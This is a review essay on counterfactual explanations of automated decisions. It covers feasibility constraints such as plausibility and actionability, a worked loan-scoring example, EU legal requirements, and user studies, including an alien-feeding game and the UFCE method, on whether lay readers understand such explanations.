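# Whether People Understand AI Explanations That Meet Feasibility Constraints

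## What makes an explanation feasible, and what it means to understand one

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to an automated decision would have to differ for the decision to change. Lenders, employers and public agencies make many decisions using machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from past cases, and those rules are often too complicated for anyone to read directly. A counterfactual explanation gives the person affected a single altered case that the model would have accepted, such as the same loan application with a higher income, without describing the rules.

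Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought counterfactuals into the debate over automated decisions and European data protection law. In their opening example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people see why a decision went as it did, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for a better result. Computer scientists have since written many programs that generate counterfactuals and check by calculation, without involving readers, that the changes are realistic and within the person's power. These conditions are called feasibility constraints. Testing whether a lay user (someone with no training in machine learning and no special knowledge of the decision's domain) understands the resulting explanation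 requires a different kind of evidence.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model takes two numbers, income and debt, both in thousands, and approves an application when

$$2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 50 \ge 0.$$

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 80 − 45 − 50 = −15, so the lender refuses. Either cutting the debt to 10 or raising the income to 47.5 would bring the score to exactly 0. Both changes are valid, meaning only that the altered application gets the desired output from the model. Each is also feasible if the applicant can carry it out.

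Now suppose the lender writes, "With a debt of 10, you would have been approved." The sentence is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the lender has a debt limit of 10. That reader would expect an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 12 to be refused, but the model gives that applicant a score of 4 and approves. The mistake can also cost the reader money. If the original applicant pays the debt down to 10 but meanwhile moves to a job that pays 38, the score is −4 and the lender refuses again.

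| Income | Debt | Score | Model's decision | Prediction from "the debt limit is 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | −15 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| 45 | 12 | 4 | Approve | Refuse |
| 38 | 10 | −4 | Refuse | Approve |

The model's debt limit rises with income. The largest debt it accepts is (2 × income − 50) / 3, which comes to 10 at an income of 40 and a little over 13 at an income of 45. The lender's sentence gives the reader one point on that line but not its slope. Wachter and colleagues' formal definition stipulates that all other variables stay constant, but the plain-language versions they printed for readers, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score" (the LSAT is the American law school entrance exam), leave that condition out. No feasibility check would catch the resulting misreading, because the checks compare the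 altered case with the model and the data, and the misreading happens afterwards, when someone interprets the explanation.

### How a program finds the change

The idea behind most of these programs is an old one from philosophy, the "closest possible world": among all the ways things could have gone differently, take the one that departs least from what happened. Wachter and colleagues turned it into an optimisation problem:

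$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \left[ \, d(x_i, x') + \lambda \, (f_w(x') - y')^2 \, \right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, the application as the person submitted it, and $x'$ is the altered input the program searches for. The function $f_w$ is the model with fixed weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the person wants. The squared term measures how far the model's output for $x'$ is from $y'$. The term $d(x_i, x')$ is the distance between the original and altered inputs, which researchers call proximity. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to distance, and the program raises it step by step until the output for $x'$ is close enough to $y'$.

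The loan example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Let the target score be 0 and let distance be the sum of the changes in thousands. Each thousand off the debt adds 3 points and each extra thousand of income adds only 2, so the program reduces the debt. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the best trade-off is a cut of 4.44 thousand, which leaves a score of −1.67, so the loan is refused. At $\lambda = 1$ the cut is 4.94 and the score is −0.17. As $\lambda$ grows, the best cut approaches 5.

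A lot hangs on the choice of $d$. Wachter and colleagues recommended adding up the absolute change in each feature after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread in the data:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Changes to a feature that varies a lot from person to person then count for less. If the deviation were 10 for incomes and 4 for debts, raising the income by 7.5 would count as 0.75 and cutting the debt by 5 would count as 1.25, so the program would switch from recommending less debt to recommending more income. Using ordinary straight-line distance, it would recommend changing both, to an income of about 42.3 and a debt of about 11.5. The "smallest change" therefore depends on both the model and the distance measure someone chose, and a refused applicant sees neither.

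Explanations generated with the recommended distance also tend to change few features, a property known as sparsity. Wachter and colleagues valued sparsity because they expected explanations with few changes to be easier to communicate and understand. This expectation is reasonable, but they did not test it with readers.

### Why the smallest change was not enough

The same paper showed that searching only for the smallest change can produce impossible values. In one demonstration, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and a program searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but with plain squared distance the program returned a race of 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the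 program returned a grade average of −1.6 in one case and 8.4 in another. Adjusting the distance for the spread of each feature brought the grade averages back into a normal range. In a second demonstration, on diabetes risk, the researchers also kept every variable within the limits seen in the training data.

Even the tidied results included some that nobody could follow as advice. One black student would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. This is worthless as recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a different decision, but it is valuable evidence because it exposes the model's dependence on race and gives the student something to contest. Whether an explanation should be actionable therefore depends on which of the three purposes it has to serve, and a program that filters out every unchangeable feature will also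 filter out some of the best grounds for complaint.

Later researchers added the missing conditions to the search. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, give the general form of the plausibility constraint. The program minimises the same two quantities as before, but $x'$ must belong to a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible cases. Some methods define $\mathcal{P}$ as the regions where training data are dense. Kuhl and colleagues were stricter and allowed only cases that occur in the training data. Besides unrealistic values, they gave another reason for the constraint, which is that a closest counterfactual can resemble an adversarial example, a change too slight for a person to notice that still flips the model's output.

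Requiring an altered case to be plausible can move it further from the original. If the nearest approved applicant on the lender's books had an income of 44 and a debt of 11 (score 5), the program would offer that profile, a total change of 8 when a change of 5 would have been enough. Plausibility here means computed closeness to the training data. Kuhl and colleagues note that in psychological studies of perceived plausibility, people find an altered case more plausible the more it resembles what actually happened. An altered case can therefore be close to the training data and still seem far from what happened to the person whose case it alters.

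Actionability needs information that the training data do not contain, because only the applicant knows what the applicant can change. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, objected that existing methods could recommend impractical steps, such as extreme changes to the input, for want of any feedback from users. In their method the user lists the features that are open to change and a range for each, and the program searches inside those limits. They illustrate the point with an altered bank loan application that wins approval but pushes the mortgage outside the range the user had set. It is valid, and it is still no use. In their terms a counterfactual is feasible when it is valid, plausible and actionable all at once. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the region the user allows, the whole search becomes

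$$\min_{x'} \; d(x_i, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y', \; x' \in \mathcal{P}, \; x' \in \mathcal{A}.$$

Suppose the loan applicant can repay at most 3 and could earn at most 45. Neither of the two single changes is then possible, but an income of 43 with a debt of 12 gives a score of 0. The explanation is now feasible for this applicant, but it changes two features instead of one. The formula cannot show whether people find the longer explanation harder to understand.

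### Understanding as something to test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers tended to judge interpretability by the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed experiments instead, and one of them, forward simulation, has become a standard test of understanding. The experimenter shows a person an explanation and a new input, and the person predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the output itself is wrong. The test probes the person's mental model, the internal picture they use to predict the system's behaviour.

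In the loan example, the experimenter might ask about the applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 12. A reader who believes in a fixed debt limit would get this wrong, but would be right about an income of 40 with a debt of either 9 or 16. That reader would score full marks on a test made only of cases like the last two. Results from forward simulation depend heavily on which cases the experimenter picks and whether any of them separate the right idea from the likely wrong one.

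Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe counterfactual simulation, where the person sees an input and an output and has to work out what would change the output. Someone who understood the rule could say that the refused applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 10 would have been approved with an income of 40.

Another way to test understanding is to ask people which features matter. Kuhl and colleagues did this with an online game in which players had to work out a good diet for imaginary aliens. At the end, players marked the plants that had made a difference. A loan version might list income, debt, age and postcode. Someone who had seen only an explanation that mentioned debt would have no reason to tick income.

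Experimenters can also measure how well people perform a task. In the alien game, the score was the size of the herd, which grew when players fed it well. Such success is close to the goal of recourse, but it is limited evidence of understanding. An applicant who cuts the debt to 10 while income stays at 40 gets the loan, but may still wrongly believe that the debt limit is fixed.

The easiest way to measure understanding is self-report, in which people rate how well they understood an explanation or how useful they found it. These ratings reflect people's experience, which matters because a person who feels lost may give up before acting, but they do not show that the person can predict or do anything. Careful studies therefore measure objective understanding (what people can do after seeing explanations) separately from self-reported understanding. Kuhl and colleagues measured both and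 found that novices learned less from plausible examples than from closest ones, although the two groups' ratings did not differ.

### Three levels of evaluation

The value of any such result depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels. One of these, application-grounded evaluation, has real people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. They say the fair baseline is how well people do with explanations written by other people. For the loan, this would mean following actual refused applicants and comparing the program's explanations with a loan officer's. Such studies are slow and expensive and need a lender's cooperation.

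Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplified tasks. Volunteers with no stake in the outcome predict decisions about invented applicants or choose the better of two explanations. This lets researchers recruit more participants and control the difficulty, but they can't study anything that depends on the decision being the participant's own. The alien game is an evaluation of this kind.

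In a functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property that stands in for explanation quality, without testing the explanations on people. The checks on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and actionability are all of this kind, and their scores are automatic metrics. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Claiming that one method is better than another because it changes fewer features therefore requires evidence that fewer changes help readers. There is little such evidence for counterfactual explanations, and a review that Kuhl and colleagues cite found that only one in three studies had involved users.

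### Fit between explanation, task and reader

Older research on charts gives one reason to doubt that any fixed set of checks can guarantee understanding. By the end of the 1980s, many experiments had compared graphs with tables, with conflicting results about which was better. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, argued in *Cognitive Fit* (1991) that the answer depends on the task. Graphs present information spatially and suit tasks such as spotting a trend or comparing patterns, while tables present it symbolically and suit tasks such as reading off an exact value. When format and task match, people form a mental picture of the problem that they can use directly, and they work faster and more accurately. Otherwise, they have to translate between the format and the task, which takes effort and can cause mistakes.

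Vessey's theory of cognitive fit centers on the match between the form of information and the task it serves. Studies of AI explanations need a wider notion of fit that also includes the reader's knowledge and mental capacity. Doshi-Velez and Kim support this addition by including a person's available time and expertise in their list of factors that might make explanation needs differ. Expertise matters because it determines the reader's "cognitive chunks", the units into which they group separate pieces of information. For example, a clinician may take in as one item what a patient has to hold as five.

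In the lender example, "a debt of 10 would have been approved" suits an applicant with a steady income who wants to know what to do next. It is a poor fit for one wondering whether a sister with a better salary should apply. The ideal explanation for that question would be the inequality itself, if the reader is comfortable with inequalities. Other readers might do better with a short table of the largest acceptable debt at several incomes. Giving both counterfactuals, the debt of 10 and the income of 47.5, is a compromise, and Wachter and colleagues suggested that several varied counterfactuals may often help more than the single closest one. The pair at least shows that income matters. A numerate reader could also work out that cutting debt by 5 has the same effect as raising income by 7.5, but only by assuming that the trade-off is the same everywhere, which is true of this model but not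 of most real ones.

### The legal duty in Europe

In the European Union, intelligibility is also a legal requirement. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that duty. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. That comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the judgment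 does not require them and sets no test for whether the recipient has understood. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk systems. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises this as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so until then the right probably applies to few systems.

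## Closest versus most realistic examples: the alien feeding game

Researchers who add a plausibility constraint accept examples that are further from the reader's own case because they expect realistic examples to be more useful. Kuhl and colleagues expected the same when they ran their alien game in November 2021. They reasoned that players who kept seeing examples typical of the data would build a better mental model of it. They knew of no earlier user study that had tested the constraint directly, and their results went against the prediction.

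### The game and its hidden rule

Each player had a pack of ten aliens, called shubs, and five plants to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, the player chose up to six leaves of each plant. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. The researchers paid everyone $4 and the ten best players another $2.

The growth rate rose with the number of plant 2 leaves, provided that the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. The researchers generated data from this rule and used it to train a decision tree, a model that makes predictions by following a series of if-then questions. In each round, the tree predicted a growth rate between 0 and 2 from the player's diet, and the program multiplied the pack size by that rate, with a minimum pack size of two.

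After every second round, players saw a summary of the last two diets and their results, along with a counterfactual for each, meaning another diet that would have done better. The continue button appeared only after ten seconds, to make players study the page.

In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), the same three researchers explain that they chose aliens because nobody has experience feeding them, so every player starts with no useful knowledge and no wrong ideas. They also tested whether explanations make a difference in the game. In two experiments, about half the players got the closest counterfactuals and the rest saw only a summary of their own choices. When the rule combined three plants, no player without counterfactuals finished with more than the minimum of two aliens, while players with counterfactuals grew their packs on average. With a simpler two-plant rule, some players improved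 without counterfactuals, but those who had them were ahead from round 5 on. Each experiment had only about 40 players, but the effects were large.

### Two kinds of better diet

To compare closest and plausible examples, Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly split them into two equal groups. The program showed the closest group the smallest change to the diet they had chosen that would have given a better result, and the plausible group the nearest better diet in the tree's training data.

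An invented case shows how the closest and most realistic examples could differ. Suppose a player feeds the pack three leaves each of plants 1 and 2, four of plant 4 and one of plant 5. Plant 2 does no good because there is too much of plant 4 and too little of plant 5. The smallest change that fixes this is removing two leaves of plant 4. If the resulting diet isn't in the training data, the program has to show the plausible group a diet that differs more from the player's.

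| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 | Leaves changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's diet | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | |
| Closest better diet | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nearest better diet in the training data | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both suggestions would work. The closest one shows directly that plant 4 matters. The one from the training data changes four plants, two of which have no effect, so the player has to work out which change mattered.

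The set-up limits what the comparison can show about realism. The full data contained every possible diet, so every diet would have counted as plausible if the tree had been trained on all of it. To make the closest and the most plausible counterfactuals differ, the researchers trained it on a sample of 10,922 of the almost 3.3 million rows. A diet missing from the training data was therefore as realistic as one in it. In Wachter and colleagues' law school data, by contrast, a grade average of 8.4 was missing because no student could have one. The alien game measures what players lose when the program moves the example further away, but players had little chance to benefit from a more realistic one.

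### The closest group fed its aliens better

The researchers removed 26 of the 100 players for failing checks set in advance, which left 40 of 50 in the closest group and 34 of 50 in the plausible group. Grounds for removal included entering the wrong number of aliens on both attention questions and repeating the same diet for several rounds without improving. That last check depends on how well someone is playing, so the uneven loss is a reason for some caution.

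Over the 12 rounds, the closest group's packs pulled ahead. The gap between the groups changed significantly as the game went on (interaction of round and group, F(11, 792) = 2.119, p = .017), but averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .112). The gap was clear only at the end, with d = 0.693 in round 11 (p = .012) and d = 1.101 in round 12 (p < .001). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

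The learning behind these late gaps was probably more gradual than it looks. Because the program multiplies the pack in every round, small advantages compound. A player whose diets always gave a growth rate of 1.2 would end with about 89 aliens, and one who always managed 1.1 would end with about 31. So slightly better feeding all along could have produced the same pattern, even if the closest group discovered nothing in round 11. Kuhl and colleagues call the interaction effect relatively small and want larger studies to confirm it.

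The groups were much closer on everything else. Decision times fell in both, with no significant difference between them (p = .630), and the survey after the game produced these averages:

| Measure | Closest group | Plausible group | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants judged correctly, "relevant" question (of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Plants judged correctly, "irrelevant" question (of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
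| Explanations were helpful (average rating) | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| Explanations were usable (average rating) | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| Explanations would help others (average rating) | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |

The researchers wondered whether their questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect subtle differences. It did detect a large one in the harder of the two experiments without a plausibility constraint, where players who had counterfactuals rated their feedback 3.70 for helpfulness and players who had only the summary rated it 1.79. Any difference in how the closest and plausible examples felt to players must have been much smaller.

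### Who knew which plants mattered

On the plant questions, someone guessing at random would judge 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average. The plausible group beat that figure on the question about relevant plants (p = .005), while the closest group did not do significantly better than chance (p = .331). Both groups beat chance on the question about irrelevant plants. The different results on relevant plants are weak evidence that the plausible group, which fed its aliens worse, understood the rule better, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups (p = .255).

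The safer reading is that the closest group's larger packs did not come with better explicit knowledge. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players had a rough mental model, which let them choose a decent diet but was too vague for them to name its ingredients. Some players may not have needed a model, since they could copy the suggested diet leaf by leaf. Pack size is the more relevant measure for a refused applicant who only wants the loan. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know which features counted, and the closest examples gave no advantage there.

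Kuhl described a later experiment with the same game in an AIhub interview, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023). Some players were told what diet would have been better, some what would have been worse, some both, and some got no explanation. Those told what would have been better raised the most aliens, and they sorted the plants more accurately than those told what would have been worse. The groups, including the one that got no explanation, did not differ in how they rated their experience.

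### Why the nearer example may have won

Psychologists use "plausible" to mean easy to imagine, likely, minimally different from reality, or a good fit with what a person already knows. Kuhl and colleagues think similarity best explains their result; players may have found the closest diets more believable because those diets looked like their own. According to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, the "nearest possible world" that people imagine must also agree with what they know of the situation. Newcomers to an alien zoo know almost nothing about it, so they can judge an example only by the number of changes. However, the survey never asked players how believable the diets seemed, so the explanation remains a guess. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) has since reported people's answers to that kind of question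 for 85 counterfactuals.

Mental load may also explain the difference, since a diet that differs in four plants is more to take in than one that differs in one. The study offers little support for this, because the two groups took about as long to choose and were about equally likely to want help with the feedback (3.20 against 3.15, p = .890). But the study timed players while they chose their next diet, not while they read the explanation, so the timing could easily have missed the extra effort. The researchers also mention that a near miss may sting and so motivate people to improve, but they did not measure this.

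Their remaining explanation is that participants lacked prior knowledge. To someone who knows nothing about alien diets, all diets are equally likely, so an example gains nothing by coming from the training data. This explanation is convincing given the game's design, and it implies that plausible examples might do better when people know the domain. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* compares familiar and unfamiliar domains in four experiments, but it tests counterfactual against causal explanations, so it doesn't settle whether closest or plausible counterfactuals work better.

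### Opinions about more careful counterfactuals

One study that used familiar situations seems to favour the constraints. Rasouli and Yu's *CARE* (2021) presented a method, also called CARE, that requires the altered case to be valid, plausible and actionable, and to keep related features consistent with each other. Rasouli and Yu left user testing for later, and Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden ran a test in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2022 workshop paper. Their 135 respondents read about a person called Charlie. In one version a neural network had predicted that Charlie would earn less than $50,000 a year, and in the other that Charlie would fail a course. Respondents saw suggestions from CARE and then one from Wachter and colleagues' original method, and rated both on questions such as whether Charlie could realistically act on them.

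113 respondents preferred CARE and 22 preferred the original method, and CARE's ratings were significantly better on all six scored questions. The comparison was uneven, however, because everyone saw CARE first and it came with five suggestions where the original method had one. Some respondents may simply have liked having options. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) also raises the possibility that a single change seems inadequate to readers.

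CARE's advantage over the original method differed between the two versions of Charlie, so the separate results are more informative than the total. Among the 66 people who read about the course, CARE did better on every scored question. Among the 69 who read about income, it did better only on the two questions about the number and variety of suggestions, where offering five suggestions instead of one is an obvious advantage. Spreitzer and colleagues trace much of the difference to age. The original method often changed only Charlie's age. Its suggestions were for the failing student to become younger, which is impossible, and for the low earner to become older, which happens without any effort. The researchers had set CARE so that age could only increase.

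Respondents, then, probably marked down advice that nobody could follow. That supports making explanations actionable, but it is little evidence about the value of closeness to the training data, which CARE changed at the same time. The result also rests on opinion, because respondents judged how well each method explained what Charlie needed to change and never had to predict a decision. The alien players could act on every suggestion they got, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

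### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to produce counterfactuals rather than judge them. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and picked 50 that it had misread. A student might see a 5 that the program had taken for a 3. Forty-two computer science students edited each image by adding or erasing pixels on screen to help the program read it correctly. The researchers also told half the students to make the smallest changes possible. In a small pilot, five more people did the same for 30 misread doodles. The researchers gave the same images to four programs that generate counterfactuals, including a version of Wachter and colleagues' method.

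People made much bigger changes than three of the four programs did. Telling the students to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but still larger than those three programs' edits. The fourth program, Revise, rebuilds the whole image from a learned model and changed at least as much as the students did. When the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while the programs adjusted scattered pixels that a viewer would hardly notice. People also completed a half-drawn pizza, and their images were generally closer to typical examples of the correct class.

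The researchers measured how securely an image belonged to the correct class by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaging its confidence. The human edits of digits scored 0.94, while the programs scored between 0.33 and 0.66. Revise scored lowest, so large changes alone did not make an image convincing. Other measures were less one-sided, and on one test of whether an image is an outlier, two of the programs scored better than people did.

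The researchers also averaged everyone's edits of an image into one before comparing it with the programs' versions. The averaged image can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so averaging can't have created the finding that people change images more than the programs do. But it may well have made the human images look more typical than any single student's drawing. The study recorded what people drew when asked to correct a program. Nobody read explanations or chose between them, so the study didn't directly test Delaney and colleagues' claim that people "prefer" such explanations.

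The students' behaviour under the smallest-change instruction suggests that people see a picture in strokes and parts. The smallest edit that makes sense to them may therefore be a whole rotor blade, which covers many pixels. In the alien game, removing two leaves is an equally small change for the player and the program. This may be why minimal changes worked well for the players and would probably work badly for people viewing images.

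### Realistic for a program and for a person

A program compares an altered case with a data set, but the people in these studies seem to have compared it with what they already knew. Players of the alien game knew only their own last diet, and examples close to it worked best. Spreitzer and colleagues' respondents knew that people cannot get younger, and the students knew what a 5 looks like and drew one. This interpretation combines three studies that measured different things (performance, opinion and drawing), and no experiment has yet varied both people's knowledge and the plausibility constraint.

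If plausible examples needed only prior knowledge to be useful, they should work well when people judge explanations of their own behaviour. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. Twenty people saw shops recommended to them based on a year of their own card payments. Each explanation listed other shops they had used, without which the recommended shop would not have been recommended. Some versions of the program checked plausibility by modelling how likely the altered spending pattern was, and others did not. People rated how much sense the explanations made from 1 to 6.

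Every version's average rating was above 4. The best-rated one had no plausibility model, and it scored higher than the two versions that added such a model to an otherwise identical search (p = .009 and p = .006). In another pair of versions, which had to push the shop five places down the list, the plausibility model made no detectable difference. The best-rated version also listed the fewest shops, about 3.0 on average against 3.4 and 3.5, and people said they found short explanations clearer. However, that version only had to lower the recommended shop's score, without making sure that the shop dropped down the list. When Černý and colleagues used the same requirement on public data, about 30% of the counterfactuals left the item among the top recommendations. With only twenty people the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that readers may be happiest with an explanation that is not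 always valid.

People don't always prefer the closest change when making it would take effort. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd workers pairs of changes that would each turn a refused loan into an approved one. The workers picked the closer change only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice, and used each person's choices in the first interview to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second interview, people chose the option that was closer by their own personal measure 80.2% of the time. All the scenarios were imaginary, so nobody had to make the changes they chose.

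In the interviews, people also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another did not think their income could rise by more than 20% without a new job. Both changes would pass a check against the training data, because many borrowers have scores above 780 and many earn over 20% more than others.

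## Explanations built from limits the user sets: a benchmark and a game

People may reject changes beyond certain limits, so UFCE (User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations), which Suffian and colleagues proposed in 2024, collects those limits from users before it starts searching. They first tested it by calculation alone. A year later, the same three researchers and Kuhl tested it on people in a new version of the alien game. Few methods have gone through both kinds of test, so UFCE can help show whether explanations that score well automatically also work for readers.

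### Searching inside the limits

After the user sets the ranges, the program looks for past cases that resemble the user's and had the desired outcome, then trims the ranges to fit the values in those cases. Suffian and colleagues call the resulting region the subspace.

UFCE then runs three searches. The simplest search changes one feature at a time. It starts with the middle of the user's range. If that value gets the desired prediction from the model, the search tries a lower value to see whether a smaller change is enough. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

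Changing two features is harder, because income and debt, say, tend to move together in real data. The program ranks pairs of features by their mutual information, a measure of how much the value of one reveals about the value of the other:

$$I(x_i, x_j) = H(x_i, x_j) - H(x_i \mid x_j) - H(x_j \mid x_i)$$

Here $H(x_i, x_j)$ is the uncertainty about both features together, and $H(x_i \mid x_j)$ is the uncertainty left about $x_i$ once $x_j$ is known. Independent features score zero. The program starts with the highest-scoring pair, picks a value for the first feature, and predicts the second with a small model trained on the data. The three-feature search adds a third feature and predicts its value from the other two.

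Every candidate must get the desired output from the model and pass a plausibility check. The check compares the density of the training data around the candidate with the density around its neighbours, and rejects outliers. The program offers the nearest candidate that meets both requirements, measuring numerical changes with the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended.

The loan applicant from the earlier example has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, can repay at most 3 and earn at most 45, and therefore has to change both. If borrowers in the lender's data typically owe 28% of their income, the two-feature search starts with an income of 42.5 and predicts a debt of 11.9, which is lower than the applicant can reach. It then moves up to 43.75 and predicts 12.25. The score is 0.75, so the program stops and reports success. An income of 43 with a debt of 12 would have needed slightly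 less total change (6 instead of 6.5).

The debt of 12.25 in this advice is what people on that income usually owe, and a pay rise would not lower the applicant's debt to that level. Suffian and colleagues say they use mutual information without trying to establish causes, but a reader who sees the two changes side by side cannot know that.

### Fifty applicants with simulated limits

The main benchmark used 50 cases from a bank loan data set and a simple linear model that classified about 97% of loans correctly. Suffian and colleagues compared UFCE with two established programs. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) returns several counterfactuals at once and balances their closeness to the original case against their variety. Actionable Recourse works with linear models and can rule out changes to features that nobody can alter. The researchers ran DiCE twice, once with the same limits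 as UFCE and once without any.

The researchers simulated these limits rather than taking them from real applicants. They used five levels of flexibility, from 20% to 100% of each feature's median absolute deviation. For income, the simulated applicant could accept a rise of about 10 at the strictest level and about 50 at the loosest. The table shows the share of the 50 cases in which each program found a feasible explanation.

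| Method | Strictest limits | Loosest limits | Average over five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFCE, three features | 60% | 96% | 82.4% |
| UFCE, two features | 36% | 88% | 59.6% |
| DiCE with the user's limits | 30% | 56% | 43.2% |
| UFCE, one feature | 16% | 38% | 26.0% |
| DiCE without limits | 8% | 16% | 12.8% |
| Actionable Recourse | 6% | 16% | 12.4% |

The gap between 82.4% and 12.8% mostly reflects the information each program was given. Actionable Recourse produced a plausible case 49 times out of 50 at every level, but only 3 to 10 of those cases were actionable, because it had never received the ranges. DiCE with the user's limits is a fairer comparison. UFCE clearly beat it when UFCE could change two or three features, but lost when it could change only one. In a later comparison on five data sets, UFCE's lead over DiCE with limits was sometimes small. On a set of films, for example,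 the three-feature version of UFCE averaged 18 feasible results and DiCE averaged 17.

UFCE also succeeded more often when it changed more features. The one-feature explanation, the shortest to read, was feasible for about a quarter of applicants, and the three-feature explanation for more than four fifths. If extra changes make an explanation harder to follow, the versions that did best on the benchmark were also the hardest to follow.

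The percentages are hard to carry over to real applicants because the lower limit for each numerical feature was always its current value. Simulated applicants could therefore accept only increases in these features, and none could offer, for example, to pay off part of a mortgage. The set-up also did not expose a quirk in the one-feature search, which, in the published pseudocode, looks for the lowest value that works. For income, that is the smallest raise. But if an applicant were willing to cut a debt of 15 to anywhere between 5 and 15, and cutting it to 10 were enough, the search would still recommend a debt close to 5.

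The researchers also set a low bar for "actionable". They wrote that an explanation qualified if it used at least 30% of the features the user had listed. But the list included every feature, so the one-feature version could never have qualified under that rule, yet it did in 14 to 23 of the 50 cases. They probably meant that at least 30% of the suggested changes had to respect the user's wishes. On that reading, a plan with three changes could pass when the user had agreed to only one.

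Suffian and colleagues warn early in the paper that an explanation can meet a user's constraints and still not suit the user's cognitive abilities, and they leave tests with people for later. After the experiments, they nevertheless call the counterfactuals "easy to understand". Their reason is that the counterfactuals lie close to the original cases (proximity) and change few features (sparsity), but no reader had yet seen the explanations.

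### One alien, three planets

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) ran the later test, reported in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*. They recruited students without a background in AI through an online education company and adapted Kuhl's earlier game. Each player looked after a single shub on three planets in turn. Leaves took time to find, and the player had a limited time budget for all three planets. A diet worked if it had enough of plants 2, 4 and 5, while plants 1 and 3 made no difference. Success on a planet earned 5 points, for a maximum of 15.

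Players chose ranges of leaves for each plant, which served as the limits for the search. One group got suggestions from UFCE, another got them from DiCE, and a control group got none. In the two explanation groups, a help button appeared when a player's choices had not led to a better diet.

Of 101 participants, 86 finished the game and the survey. The researchers then excluded 13 people who had failed an attention check and 3 whose records had been mixed up, leaving 24 in the control group, 20 with UFCE and 26 with DiCE. They excluded 10 of the 36 people who had finished with DiCE, but only 3 of the 23 who had finished with UFCE.

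Players with UFCE scored higher than players with DiCE (p = .022 after adjusting for the comparisons among the three groups), and both did better than the control group. The survey then asked which plants had mattered, as Kuhl's had. Both explanation groups again beat the control group (p = .014 for UFCE and p = .026 for DiCE), but UFCE players were no better than DiCE players at identifying the plants (adjusted p = 1), even though they had fed their shub better.

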